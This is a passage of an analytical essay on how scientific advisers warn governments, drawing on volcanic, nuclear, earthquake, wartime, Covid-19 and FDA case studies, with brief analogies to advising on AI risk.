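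The scientists were also lucky with the eruption's pace. Richard Hoblitt told Live Science's *Pinatubo* that the pace was "just about right" for people to react, whereas many eruptions drag on until people lose patience. Even so, Punongbayan and colleagues wrote that Pinatubo "almost overtook us" and that, in hindsight, they should have worried less about overstating the danger and more about speeding up preparations.

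### Fukushima

At Pinatubo the scientists lived on the base of an organisation they were warning and kept their independence by sharing everything they found. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament, the Diet, described a much less healthy closeness in its inquiry into the nuclear accident at Fukushima Daiichi, which followed the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. The commission's members included a seismologist, a doctor, a former chief prosecutor and a science journalist, according to the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*.

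beSpacific's *Report* reproduces the commission's main conclusion. It called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the company that ran the plant. The commission thought the root causes lay in how the organisations and their regulation worked, rather than in any individual's competence. Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, wrote that the disaster "could and should have been foreseen and prevented", as IBTimes UK's *Fukushima Tsunami Nuclear Disaster Man-Made, Investigation Finds* reported.

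This resembles the capture that critics of embedding fear. A regulator is one of the few parties that can make a company spend money on a danger it would rather discount. Once the regulator shares the company's aims, a scientist whose warning the company dismissed has nobody else inside the system to turn to. In the cheap-talk model, capture could improve decisions only if the adviser kept looking for danger and reported everything they found. The commission's findings give reason to doubt that advisers do this in practice.

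A later review published by International House of Japan (2026) emphasises safety culture, meaning habits such as questioning assumptions. It cites the Diet commission's finding of a "distortion of risk management at TEPCO" and argues that a better culture might have helped the company deal with the tsunami and keep the reactor cores cool. This may well be right, but it is hard to test, because almost any organisation's safety culture looks poor after an accident, and few people examine the culture at similar plants that have not been hit by a large tsunami.

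### L'Aquila

In the Italian city of L'Aquila, a reassurance spread instead of a warning. Small earthquakes had shaken the area for months when a stronger one, of magnitude 4.1, struck on 30 March 2009. According to Physics World, Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, ordered the national committee on major risks to meet in the city the next day. *Victims of the earthquake v. Barberi et al*, a note on the later court case, says the meeting was meant to give a frightened population serious information.

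DW's *Italian court clears experts in quake trial* reports that the public heard there was "no danger" because the small shocks were relieving seismic pressure. Six days after the meeting, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Victims' relatives said the reassurance had persuaded many residents to stay in their homes. Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal* reports that prosecutors traced the reassurance to statements by Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, who also served on the committee.

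De Bernardinis held two roles that are better kept separate. As an official he had a reason to calm the city, and as a member of the committee he could appear to speak for science. Nobody could have predicted that a large earthquake would strike that week, but the message that reached the public was that the experts had predicted none would. The scientists might have prevented this by promptly issuing a statement in their own words.

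In October 2012 a court sentenced De Bernardinis and the six scientists to six years in prison each. It had convicted them of negligently playing down the risk, as Mackinnon (2014) noted in reporting the appeal, though some news reports described the sentences as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake. The appeal judges cleared the six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, confirmed the acquittals on 20 November 2015, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, a statement by Italy's geophysics institute, INGV. It also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

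Courts have disagreed about whether the reassurance led to deaths. L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake* reports that judges in a later civil case refused compensation to the families of young people who died and blamed the victims' own "incautious conduct". They also ordered the families to pay almost 14,000 euros in legal costs.

The American Geophysical Union feared that prosecutions would discourage scientists from advising governments, according to PreventionWeb's *Italy court overturns conviction of scientists over quake warning*. Those who keep advising may exaggerate a danger if they risk prison for understating it but face no penalty for overstating it, and officials who know this will discount their warnings. Legal protection for honest advice therefore also helps the people who receive it.

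### La Soufrière and the problem of false alarms

Officials in Colombia feared paying for an unnecessary evacuation. The French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe had something close to one in 1976, when the volcano La Soufrière showed signs of unrest. Experts quarrelled in public about the danger, the authorities ordered a mass evacuation, and no major eruption followed. *Stochastic Modeling of Past Volcanic Crises* describes the crisis as one of the most controversial because of that evacuation.

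The authorities had some reason for concern. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) reports 3,189 volcanic earthquakes between July 1975 and early July 1976, of which people felt 64. During one swarm in late 1975, earthquakes occurred at about twenty times the usual rate. That November, a scientist warned the prefect, the French state's representative on the island, that the unrest could lead to an eruption.

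Hincks and colleagues wanted to know how likely an eruption had looked on the evidence available at each stage. They compared the problem to medical diagnosis, in which a doctor infers a hidden illness from several unreliable symptoms. They used a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of linked causes and observations with a probability attached to each link. According to Komorowski et al. in *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest*, the probabilities came from structured expert elicitation, a formal procedure for collecting and combining specialists' estimates.

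An invented example shows how such a network works. Suppose the chance that magma is rising starts at 10%. An earthquake swarm appears 80% of the time when magma is rising and 20% of the time when it isn't, so a swarm raises the chance to 31%. Unusual gas appears 60% of the time with rising magma and 20% without. If the two signs were independent, seeing both would raise the chance to 57%. But hot groundwater might cause both. Suppose that, when there is a swarm but no rising magma, unusual gas appears 50% of the time. Seeing both signs then raises the chance to only 35%. Two experts can read the same instruments and reach very different conclusions because they disagree about how closely the two signs are linked. To build a network, they must state that disagreement as a number, which is more useful to a prefect than a dispute in the newspapers.

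Whether the evacuation was justified also depends on the decision threshold, which is the chance of disaster above which officials should evacuate. If an evacuation does a twentieth of the harm it would prevent, the threshold is 5%. At a 35% chance of disaster, officials should therefore evacuate, even though the evacuation will probably turn out to have been unnecessary. An evacuation also does more harm the longer it lasts, so officials may be right to order one in July but wrong to continue it in November.

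Reanalysis is not entirely free of hindsight either. Experts who estimate the probabilities decades later know that no major eruption came, and this may lead them to judge the signs as less alarming.

Beyond volcanoes, the best-known collection of neglected warnings is the European Environment Agency's two-volume *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001 and 2013). The first volume examined whether people could have acted early enough to prevent harm from a selection of hazards to workers, public health and the environment, and drew twelve lessons. Such a collection consists mainly of dangers that turned out to be real, so it cannot show how often early action would have been a waste. The 2013 volume includes a chapter by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, on the complaint that regulators have acted against dangers that did not exist.

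Alleged false alarms are hard to confirm. If a regulator bans a chemical and nobody falls ill, the chemical may have been harmless, the ban may have worked, or the illness may take thirty years to appear. A reviewer also has to decide how to classify a warning that was wrong but led to no costly action, and a ban that pushed manufacturers towards something worse. The number of false alarms depends on these choices. Even an agreed number would not give a rate, because nobody has counted all the warnings that regulators received.

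### Hindsight and missing successes

The signs at Ruiz were much more confusing to the people watching the volcano than they are to readers who already know that the map was correct. The National Research Council's *The November 13, 1985 Eruption and Subsequent Lahars* (1991) records that activity declined for about three weeks after late September, and that visiting scientists found the gas vents quieter in October. Continuous tremors began on 10 November, but geologists who climbed to the summit on 12 November saw no clear sign of an imminent explosion.

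The scientists at Pinatubo had the same difficulty in May 1991. They could not distinguish its earthquakes from those at Rabaul in Papua New Guinea, Long Valley in California and the Phlegraean Fields in Italy, where similar activity had gone on for years without an eruption. Earthquakes precede most volcanic disasters, so anyone who studies only disasters will conclude that officials ignored an obvious sign. If the 25% figure from INGEOMINAS was right, three out of four such swarms were not followed by a large eruption, but few books cover those cases.

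Successful warnings are also less well documented. Ruiz erupted again four years after the eruption that buried Armero, and PreventionWeb's *A lesson in vulnerability* reports that people evacuated and nobody died. The later eruption is far less famous, although we may learn more from it about how to design a warning system.

This imbalance can make a useful design feature look useless. Suppose that 90 out of 100 emergency committees include a scientist, and that having one halves the chance of a failed response, from 40% to 20%. The 90 committees with a scientist would then produce 18 failures and the 10 without would produce 4. Someone who read the inquiries into all 22 failures would find that 82% of the committees had included a scientist, and might conclude that a seat does no good. INGEOMINAS had a seat on the regional committee and the response still failed, which shows that a seat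 isn't enough but not whether it helps. Pinatubo presents the reverse problem. The response there succeeded with alert levels, face-to-face briefings, a frightening video, American equipment and a volcano that escalated at a manageable pace, and a single success can't show which of these mattered.

### Design features that recur

Some features still deserve more weight than others, because the accounts show how they worked or what happened without them. The clearest example is an agreement, made before the emergency, on what officials will do at each level of danger. Colombia had an accurate map but no settled procedure for getting a warning to the people of Armero. In the Philippines, officials could widen the evacuation as the alert level rose, without debating again what the instrument readings meant. For the hypothetical break-in at the water utilities, an AI advisory panel could similarly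 get ministers to agree, before anyone runs the test, on what result would justify delaying a release.

Experts' contact with the people who must carry out the action seems to matter at least as much as their contact with senior officials. INGEOMINAS persuaded a regional committee, but the town still did not evacuate. PHIVOLCS sat on a national council and also sent its scientists to governors and mayors. An AI adviser in the prime minister's office might never meet the engineers at water utilities who would have to act on a warning.

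Advisers also need their own measurements, preferably of more than one kind. The helicopter flight gave the Pinatubo team a reason to reject a reassuring outside opinion, but it depended on access that the Air Force could have refused. The team protected its independence by deciding in advance who would receive the results and in what order. An embedded evaluator at an AI company could ask for a similar rule before starting work. L'Aquila suggests that experts should also publish their conclusions themselves, so that an official with a calming message cannot speak for them.

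False alarms do less harm when the first precautions are small. PHIVOLCS moved 5,000 people in April on evidence that would hardly have justified moving 60,000, although those 5,000 had to leave home while it was still uncertain of the danger. The same approach might suit a disputed forecast, such as the claim that future AI systems will escape human control, because officials can take a small precaution without first settling who is right. But the Pinatubo team knew from the geological record that the volcano had produced huge eruptions before, and it could watch gas emissions rise tenfold in two weeks. Officials dealing with loss of control have no past case to consult and no agreed measurement for deciding when to take the next, larger step.

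## Scientific advisers inside government, from wartime Britain to Covid-19

At Ruiz and Pinatubo, scientists advised emergency committees and local officials. Other scientists have worked in regular contact with a prime minister or president. British advisers did so during the Second World War and the Covid-19 pandemic, and an American committee did so from 1957 to 1973.

### Lindemann and Tizard

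C. P. Snow, a novelist and former civil servant, told the story of Britain's wartime scientific advisers in lectures at Harvard in 1960 and in his book *Science and Government*. Henry Tizard chaired a government committee on air defence from 1935 and wanted to prioritise radar. Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist and close friend of Winston Churchill, joined the committee and preferred other ideas, such as dropping bombs on enemy aircraft from above. According to The Spectator's *Salesmen in Power* (1961), a review of Snow's book, the other members outnumbered and overruled Lindemann.

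Their positions reversed when Churchill became prime minister in 1940. Tizard was the government's most senior scientific adviser, and Lindemann had no official post. In a passage that The Washington Times (2013) quotes, Snow says Tizard realised during one conversation with Lindemann that his own authority was over, and Tizard resigned within three weeks. Snow called this "court politics", which means trying to exert power through someone who has a great deal of it.

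In 1942 Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, estimated how much German housing British bombers could destroy. In Snow's account, Tizard thought the estimate about five times too high and the physicist Patrick Blackett thought it six times too high, but neither could stop the bombing policy it supported. The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (1960) reports Snow's claim that a postwar survey found the estimate ten times too high. If those figures are right, the critics' own estimates were about twice as high as they should have been, but still much closer than Lindemann's.

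In the cheap-talk model, no information is lost when an adviser shares the leader's aims. Lindemann and Churchill came close to this, since Snow says they worked on scientific decisions "as one mind". But Churchill still received a wrong number. A second scientist with the same access to Churchill might have made the two sides compare their calculations in front of him. Snow concluded, in a passage quoted by BBC's *A Point of View*, that a lone scientist among non-scientists is dangerous "whoever he is".

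The Spectator (1962) objected that Cherwell had power because Churchill listened to him, not because of any constitutional arrangement. A rule requiring several scientific advisers would not have stopped Churchill from listening to only one. The dates also weaken Snow's case. The Air Ministry ordered the bombing of whole urban areas on 14 February 1942, about six weeks before Cherwell sent Churchill his estimate. Britain also had few other ways to attack Germany at the time, so an accurate estimate might not have changed the decision.

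Snow's contrast between the two men also omits a warning that Lindemann got right. In June 1940 R. V. Jones, a young intelligence scientist, concluded that German bombers were following radio beams to their targets. Tizard was sceptical, but Lindemann took the idea to Churchill, who ordered a search, and an aircraft soon found the beams. Lindemann's private access to Churchill, which protected a bad estimate in 1942, had here helped a good warning reach him despite Tizard's doubts. One difference is that an aircraft could check for the beams in a night, while nobody could check the bombing estimate until much of the bombing was over.

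### The President's Science Advisory Committee

President Dwight Eisenhower brought the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) into the White House in late 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. AIP's *United States. President's Science Advisory Committee* names its early chairmen, James Killian, George Kistiakowsky and Jerome Wiesner, who were also science advisers to the president. *Advice and Dissent*, a 1974 book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, describes panels that drew on several hundred scientists, with a full-time staff of about a dozen. The committee's main purpose was to give the president and the Budget Bureau an independent check on the "sometimes self-serving recommendations" that government agencies sent to the White House.

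This check mattered in the debate over nuclear testing. Eisenhower had heard mostly from the Atomic Energy Commission and from weapons scientists who opposed a test ban. In 1958 PSAC told him that a ban would favour the United States. He proposed technical talks with the Soviet Union on how to detect tests, experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer, and a moratorium began in the autumn. But Eisenhower never got the comprehensive ban he wanted, and the 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests. Because he already leaned towards arms control, the episode shows that an inside committee can help a president act against his own agencies, but not what happens when the president dislikes the committee's advice.

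Richard Nixon disliked the committee's advice on two expensive projects, one of which was a supersonic airliner. *Advice and Dissent* lists the airliner's first advocates as the aircraft industry, the aviation agencies and the Air Force, who feared that Soviet or Anglo-French aircraft would dominate the market. It also quotes an assessment that found "no economic justification" for the project. In 1969 Richard Garwin, a physicist and PSAC member, led a panel for the White House that recommended ending the programme. The administration kept the panel's report secret. Garwin then testified against the airliner in Congress, which stopped the funding in 1971.

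The other project was Safeguard, a system for shooting down missiles, for which Nixon sought funding in early 1969. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, claimed that a committee that had studied the system supported it. *Advice and Dissent* records that Sidney Drell, a physicist on the committee, responded that Foster had attributed recommendations to the committee that it had not made. As at L'Aquila, an official had spoken for the experts, but this time one of them corrected him in public.

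Nixon abolished PSAC in early 1973 and gave some of the science adviser's duties to Guyford Stever, the director of the National Science Foundation. The usual explanation is that past and present PSAC members and consultants, officially speaking as private citizens, had publicly challenged the president's programmes. Stever (2002) confirms in his memoir, *In War and Peace*, that this was one immediate reason. He inherited part of the committee's work, so he was well placed to know, but he does not present this explanation as the only one. The committee also survived for about four years after the argument over missile defence began.

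PSAC is only one case, but its history suggests that a body inside government can give unwelcome advice in private for a long time, and is at much greater risk once its members take the disagreement to Congress or the newspapers. This leaves advisers with an awkward choice. Garwin might have helped protect the committee by staying silent, but Congress would then have voted without hearing from the scientist who led the president's own review. In 1976 Congress created a new White House science office by law, which makes it harder for a president to abolish the office but doesn't require him or her to listen to it.

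### How SAGE reached ministers during Covid-19

Snow wanted protection against a lone adviser, and Britain's arrangements for the Covid-19 pandemic provided some of it. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) brings together scientists from universities, industry and government for a particular emergency. Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, held its first Covid-19 meeting on 22 January 2020 and chaired it with Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England. By February 2022 SAGE had met 105 times, and more than 350 scientists had contributed, mostly without pay.

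Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chaired the public inquiry into the pandemic. Her report on how the UK's four governments made decisions, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), describes a system in which only Vallance and Whitty carried SAGE's conclusions to ministers. They briefed the prime minister, Boris Johnson, regularly and were in effect advisers in his office, supported by a large group of outside experts.

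SAGE at first reported to COBR, the government's emergency committee. In mid-March 2020 the government set up new ministerial groups. For about two months Vallance found it less clear how scientific advice reached them, although he still presented it directly in Downing Street. In May the government replaced these groups with one committee for strategy, one for operations and a central taskforce. Vallance said ministers then asked better questions.

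Hallett concluded that SAGE gave high-quality advice under great pressure, but that the governments' response was "too little, too late". She found that the governments failed to appreciate how large or urgent the threat was in early 2020 (Ireland, 2025, *Government response to COVID-19 was ‘too little too late’, inquiry concludes*). Johnson did not chair COBR until 2 March. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, it was clear by 13 March that there were several times as many cases as the government had thought. Advisory restrictions followed on 16 March and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March.

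These findings are compatible, because good advice can still lead to a late response if it fails at a later step. They may also make the advisers look slightly better than they were, since some of the delay came from the advice itself.

### Questions that were too narrow or never asked

Officials often asked SAGE the wrong questions. Vallance said many were "too granular for the evidence that was available", and requests to test very specific policies overwhelmed the modelling sub-group. The chair of the behavioural sub-group found some early requests vague. Departments also bypassed the normal channel by sending requests directly to sub-groups, sometimes with almost impossible deadlines. Scientists spent time finding out what officials wanted to know before answering.

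The most damaging gap may have been that nobody asked about lockdowns early enough. The modelling sub-group could choose its own work, and its members often brought analyses that no official had requested. But John Edmunds, one of the modellers, told Hallett that the group was slow to examine lockdowns in detail. "It was not clear to me that such radical measures were politically acceptable," he said, so the group spent less time on them in early March than it should have.

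The modellers were therefore free to work on their own initiative but held back because they were guessing what politicians would tolerate. Edmunds's evidence suggests that this happened because they were too far from ministers, rather than because closeness put them under pressure, as Sherman Kent feared. They were not part of ministers' discussions, did not know the government's aims, and assumed its limits were narrower than they turned out to be. This fits Willmoore Kendall's view that analysts had to know what a government was able and willing to do.

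Vallance and Whitty knew more about the government's thinking, but Edmunds said they were "scrupulous" about not repeating private discussions to SAGE. Hallett thought this protected the scientists from outside influence, but it also left them unsure whether anyone had used their work. James Rubin, who chaired the behavioural sub-group, said advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole". Hallett wanted governments to explain their objectives to advisers and tell them how they had used the advice, which ministers can do without telling scientists what to conclude.

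### Consensus and groupthink

SAGE's minutes gave ministers a single agreed view. The practice followed Deirdre Hine's review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which recommended a "unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". Whitty said this did not mean inventing agreement where none existed. SAGE tried to describe the central view and, where necessary, the range of opinion around it, but the minutes left out minority opinions and only occasionally recorded how confident the group was.

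Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in the modelling sub-group, argued that a single view gives ministers too few options and pushes them towards one course of action, and that reporting the majority's view could give an impression of groupthink. Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, defended consensus. He said that a prime minister who heard several conflicting opinions would simply ask the two chief advisers which one to believe, and the decision would rest on one person's judgement. Snow's objection to Lindemann therefore supports consensus as well as dissent, because a leader who hears an open dispute may resolve it by turning to a favourite.

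Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling sub-group, estimated that reaching consensus added at most two days. Hallett considered the delay worthwhile. That is probably right for most of the pandemic, but two days can matter a lot at the start. If infections double every three days, they rise by about 59% in two days. In a slower-moving emergency, or when ministers would not have acted any sooner, the same delay does little harm.

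The group's membership probably mattered as much as how it reached agreement. Vallance and Whitty chose the first participants quickly, and Vallance acknowledged a tendency to appoint scientists who were already "known". One modeller, Leon Danon, complained that teams from two London universities dominated his sub-group. Whitty replied that a much larger group would have had less time to argue about the science.

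Hallett found the consensus method effective on balance, but wanted minutes to state levels of confidence and explain the causes of uncertainty. A submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) argued that SAGE's process did not require anyone to suppress dissent, and cited participants who remembered robust debates. This answers a charge of censorship better than it answers Woolhouse's criticism, because people can disagree freely in a meeting without the minutes making their disagreement clear to ministers.

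### What ministers did with the advice

Johnson had two expert advisers, but Vallance often found it hard to make him understand the evidence. In May 2020 Vallance wrote in his diary that the prime minister was "clearly bamboozled" by the evidence on schools. In July he noted that Johnson struggled with doubling times (how long infections take to double), a basic concept for anyone deciding whether to wait another week. Helen MacNamara, a senior civil servant, said many ministers lacked confidence with technical material.

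Ministers also confused forecasts with scenarios. A forecast is an estimate of what is likely, such as the number of cases next week, while a scenario is a projection of what would happen under specified conditions, such as no new restrictions. In autumn 2020 the government publicly used the modellers' draft worst-case scenarios to justify a second lockdown. When the restrictions came in and the worst case did not happen, newspapers and politicians criticised the modellers for failed predictions. People who warn about AI risks could face the same criticism if the precautions worked.

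The Treasury's advice was much less developed. The government had no economic equivalent of SAGE, and the Treasury did not believe it could produce a meaningful estimate of a lockdown's overall cost. In September 2020, SAGE listed a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown, among the measures ministers should consider immediately. A Treasury briefing for the chancellor called the economic effects "catastrophic" and advised him to "push back strongly", but did not analyse the economic effects of letting infections rise. England's second lockdown did not begin until 5 November.

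Johnson had also sought other opinions, meeting scientists on 20 September who disagreed with the case for tighter restrictions, including Carl Heneghan of Oxford University. This was reasonable for a prime minister to do, and it makes the autumn delay hard to describe as a simple failure to listen. He had to weigh one warning against another, and only the epidemiologists had tried to calculate the outcome of both courses of action. Keir Starmer, prime minister when the report came out, told Parliament that the report found the advice had lacked proper economic and social modelling (Hansard, 2025).

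Bad working relationships made all this harder. *Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025) reports Hallett's finding that a toxic culture at the centre of government made advice and decision-making less efficient. An adviser gains less from working near a leader's office if the people there work badly together.

Ministers often said in public that they were "following the science", using some version of the phrase at 15 of 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Whitty thought the phrase could mislead people because ministers also had to consider economic, social and practical matters. Vallance thought ministers sometimes wanted to hide behind it. The two advisers appeared beside the prime minister at press conferences, which strengthened the impression that scientists were making the decisions. Hallett thought this confusion might have contributed to the abuse some scientists received.

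The public could not check the scientific advice until 29 May 2020, when the government first published SAGE's minutes. By then David King, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, had formed a rival group, Independent SAGE, which offered its advice openly. Vallance, who had pressed for publication himself, later agreed that it should have started at the beginning. He won the right to have the advice published, though only with the Cabinet Office's permission, and unlike the members of PSAC, he did not lose his access.

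### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

Hallett concluded that the lockdown of 23 March 2020 should have come a week earlier. The summary of her report said modelling had "established" that this would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The percentage came from a team at Imperial College London that included the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson. The Inquiry calculated the 23,000 by comparing the model's estimate with the actual total. Together, the two figures imply about 48,000 actual deaths, and 25,000 if lockdown had come a week earlier.

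One week could make such a difference because infections multiply until restrictions make them fall. If infections double every week, starting restrictions a week earlier means the decline begins from half as many infections, and the rest of the wave is about half as large. If they double twice a week, the rest of the wave is about a quarter as large. The Imperial model was far more detailed, but its result also depended on how fast the virus was spreading at a time when Britain was testing few people.

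Heneghan and his colleague Tom Jefferson objected that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as historical fact (Johnston 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, GB News). Heneghan had been one of the dissenters at Johnson's September meeting, so he was hardly a neutral critic. But Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation made a narrower version of the same complaint in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, saying that the word "established" overstated the certainty of the result.

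The regulator also found that the summary had misdescribed the model. Ferguson confirmed that his team had modelled a scenario in which both the mandatory lockdown and the voluntary measures, which the government announced on 16 March, began a week earlier. The estimate of 23,000 deaths prevented therefore depends on both changes. Bringing forward the lockdown alone would presumably have prevented fewer, because people would not have begun to reduce their contacts as early.

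In the Inquiry's reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah accepted that "established" was too definite and noted that the full report used more careful language. He maintained that Hallett's conclusion about timing rested on all the evidence, and the regulator had not questioned that conclusion. The direction of the effect seems secure, since starting from fewer infections leads to fewer deaths, but the figure itself is much less certain. It also doesn't show how much of the lost week was due to slow advice and how much to slow ministers, which a designer of advisory bodies would most like to know.

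### Recommendations and the government's reply

The Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, found that the UK had prepared for the wrong kind of pandemic, influenza, and that groupthink had weakened the advice ministers received. Advisers and officials who all accept the same plan have little reason to look for dangers it doesn't cover. Dunton (2025), in *Covid Inquiry*, writes that the second report described misleading assurances that the country was well prepared.

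Hallett recommended that the governments simplify their emergency structures (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry Recommendations*). She also recommended a new independent body, established by law, for emergency preparedness and resilience across the UK, and called this the most important of her ten recommendations. Ministers sidestepped that proposal in their January 2025 reply, according to *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (Markson, 2025). The UK Government said it would consider the recommendations within a wider review of national resilience, and it published an action plan in July 2025.

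The second report made 19 recommendations, and the UK Government (2026) said in March that it "broadly agrees" with them. By then, new guidance already invited the chief scientific advisers of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to SAGE from the start of an emergency. The government has also drafted plans for a central taskforce to coordinate advice and tested parts of them in a national exercise in autumn 2025.

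On other points, the government's reply promised less than Hallett had asked for. She wanted a register of experts that officials would regularly refresh through open calls for applications. The government said it already had a register, promised to improve it, and described open calls as something to explore in the longer term. She also wanted governments to publish technical advice and minutes routinely, with limited exceptions. The government promised to publish SAGE's papers as soon as practicable but left future ministers to decide whether disclosure might do harm, with public opinion among the factors to consider. A minister could therefore withhold advice because it was likely to cause alarm, even though people outside government would most want to read such advice.

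### Comparisons within the UK and with Sweden and Norway

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland used SAGE's advice but arranged their own advisers differently. Scotland formed an advisory group that sent its government unrequested advice eight times, including on testing. But Gregor Smith, Scotland's Chief Medical Officer for most of 2020, attended only 8 of the group's 40 meetings that year, and members struggled to reach senior decision-makers. In Wales, the public health agency normally spoke to ministers through the Chief Medical Officer. Mark Drakeford, the first minister, could not rule out that hearing the agency's views more directly in early 2020 would have changed what his government did.

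Northern Ireland placed its main medical adviser deepest inside the administration. Michael McBride, the Chief Medical Officer, also helped to run the health department and had responsibility for policy there. He admitted that he could seem to be wearing "two hats". He and one colleague largely controlled the flow of scientific advice to the other ministers, who did not see the minutes of the local advisory group. When that colleague was ill for nearly six weeks, nobody else set up the group. Hallett recommended removing McBride's post from the department's management. But she found no evidence that ministers had ever asked for the group's papers, so the department was not solely responsible for the secrecy.

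All four governments nevertheless imposed a lockdown on the same day. The differences between their advisory systems may have affected many smaller decisions, but they can't explain the timing of the largest one. The four governments had too much in common, including SAGE's advice and their dependence on the Treasury in London for money.

Sweden gave its experts far more power. Its Public Health Agency largely set policy, and ministers by convention leave agencies considerable independence. The agency relied mostly on voluntary measures and never ordered a general lockdown. Sweden's commission of inquiry concluded in 2022 that avoiding a lockdown had been broadly right, but that the early measures were too few and too late and that the government had depended too much on the agency. In Norway, the authorities closed schools on 12 March 2020 although the Institute of Public Health had advised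 milder steps, so giving experts more influence would have made the response less cautious at that moment.

By July 2020 Sweden's death rate from Covid-19 was about ten times Norway's but lower than the UK's. Whether Sweden's record counts for or against rule by experts therefore depends on which country it is compared with. Neither comparison separates the effect of the advisory system from the effects of when the virus arrived, how people lived, how well care homes protected their residents, and how far people changed their behaviour without orders. Nor does either separate how much power the experts had from what they believed. If Sweden's agency had judged the virus as Imperial College's modellers did, the same system might have produced one of Europe's earliest lockdowns.

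## Statistical studies of when expert advice is followed

Sweden, Norway and the UK differed in too many ways for researchers to learn much about their advisers by comparing death rates. Researchers can learn more from an organisation that makes the same kind of decision hundreds of times, because the effects of personality and timing tend to average out. Some of the longest records of such decisions come from American regulators.

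### Committee votes on medicines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Before deciding, it can ask a committee of outsiders, mostly medical and scientific experts, to vote on a question such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The vote doesn't bind the FDA, and the meetings are normally public, so anyone can compare the vote with the FDA's decision.

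*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covers 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 at which committees voted on drugs or medical devices. The FDA went against the committee 22% of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than its advisers. It disagreed more often when the committee itself was divided, but press coverage and members' conflicts of interest had no detectable association with disagreement.

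In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) studied advisory committee votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA followed 262 of the 298 votes they could compare with a decision, or 88%. When the FDA disagreed with a committee about a new drug, it had usually approved the drug against the committee's advice.

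The two results are easier to reconcile once we know how long the researchers waited before checking what the FDA had done. Daval and colleagues checked twice:

| New drugs | One year after the vote | By 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee in favour, FDA had approved | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Committee against, FDA had not approved | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was stricter | 22 of 30 (73%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |

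(The last column leaves out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug replaced.)

After one year, the FDA looks stricter than its advisers, much as Zhang and colleagues found, mainly because it had not yet approved drugs that it approved later. Over the following years it also approved many drugs that committees had opposed. Approval typically took 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one, and 700 days is long enough for a company to produce new evidence. A late approval therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the FDA overruled its advisers, although it rarely asked the committee to look at the new evidence. The advisers voted to wait for trial results on two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, but the FDA approved both before the results came in.

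A vote to restrict a medicine that people already take is closer to a warning than a vote against a new drug, which isn't yet on sale and whose maker has to prove its case. The FDA followed 23 of 26 votes on such safety questions. In the other three, it declined to take the step its advisers wanted, which in one case was to stop selling inhaled epinephrine without a prescription. Zhang and colleagues also found more disagreement about safety than about approvals, and the FDA tended to take fewer safety actions than its committees recommended. The numbers are small (RAPS's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* counts 27 safety meetings in that sample), but advisers seem to find it harder to get a product restricted than to keep one off the market.

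### Agreement and influence

Even 88% agreement doesn't show that the committees changed many decisions. By November 2022 the FDA had approved 78% of the new drugs in the table, and committees had favoured 71% of them. If votes and decisions had been unrelated, they would still have matched about 62% of the time. The actual rate is much higher, but advisers and FDA staff read the same trial results and could reach the same conclusion independently. Daval and colleagues add that the FDA might organise a committee to favour the decision it already wants.

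The FDA also chooses when to consult its advisory committees. It held 50 committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. An earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite found that committees reviewed more than half of new drugs before approval in 2010 but only 6% in 2021. An agency could reach 100% agreement by consulting experts only when it expected them to agree, so the rate at which it follows advice means little unless we also know how often it avoids asking for it. This is a good reason to let an advisory body issue advice on its own initiative.

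*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a scoping review, interprets the FDA's failure to reconvene committees as a way to protect its reputation. That may be true, but counts of meetings can't show a motive. The FDA had seen that overruling a committee could cause public controversy, as happened when it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after a nearly unanimous vote against it.

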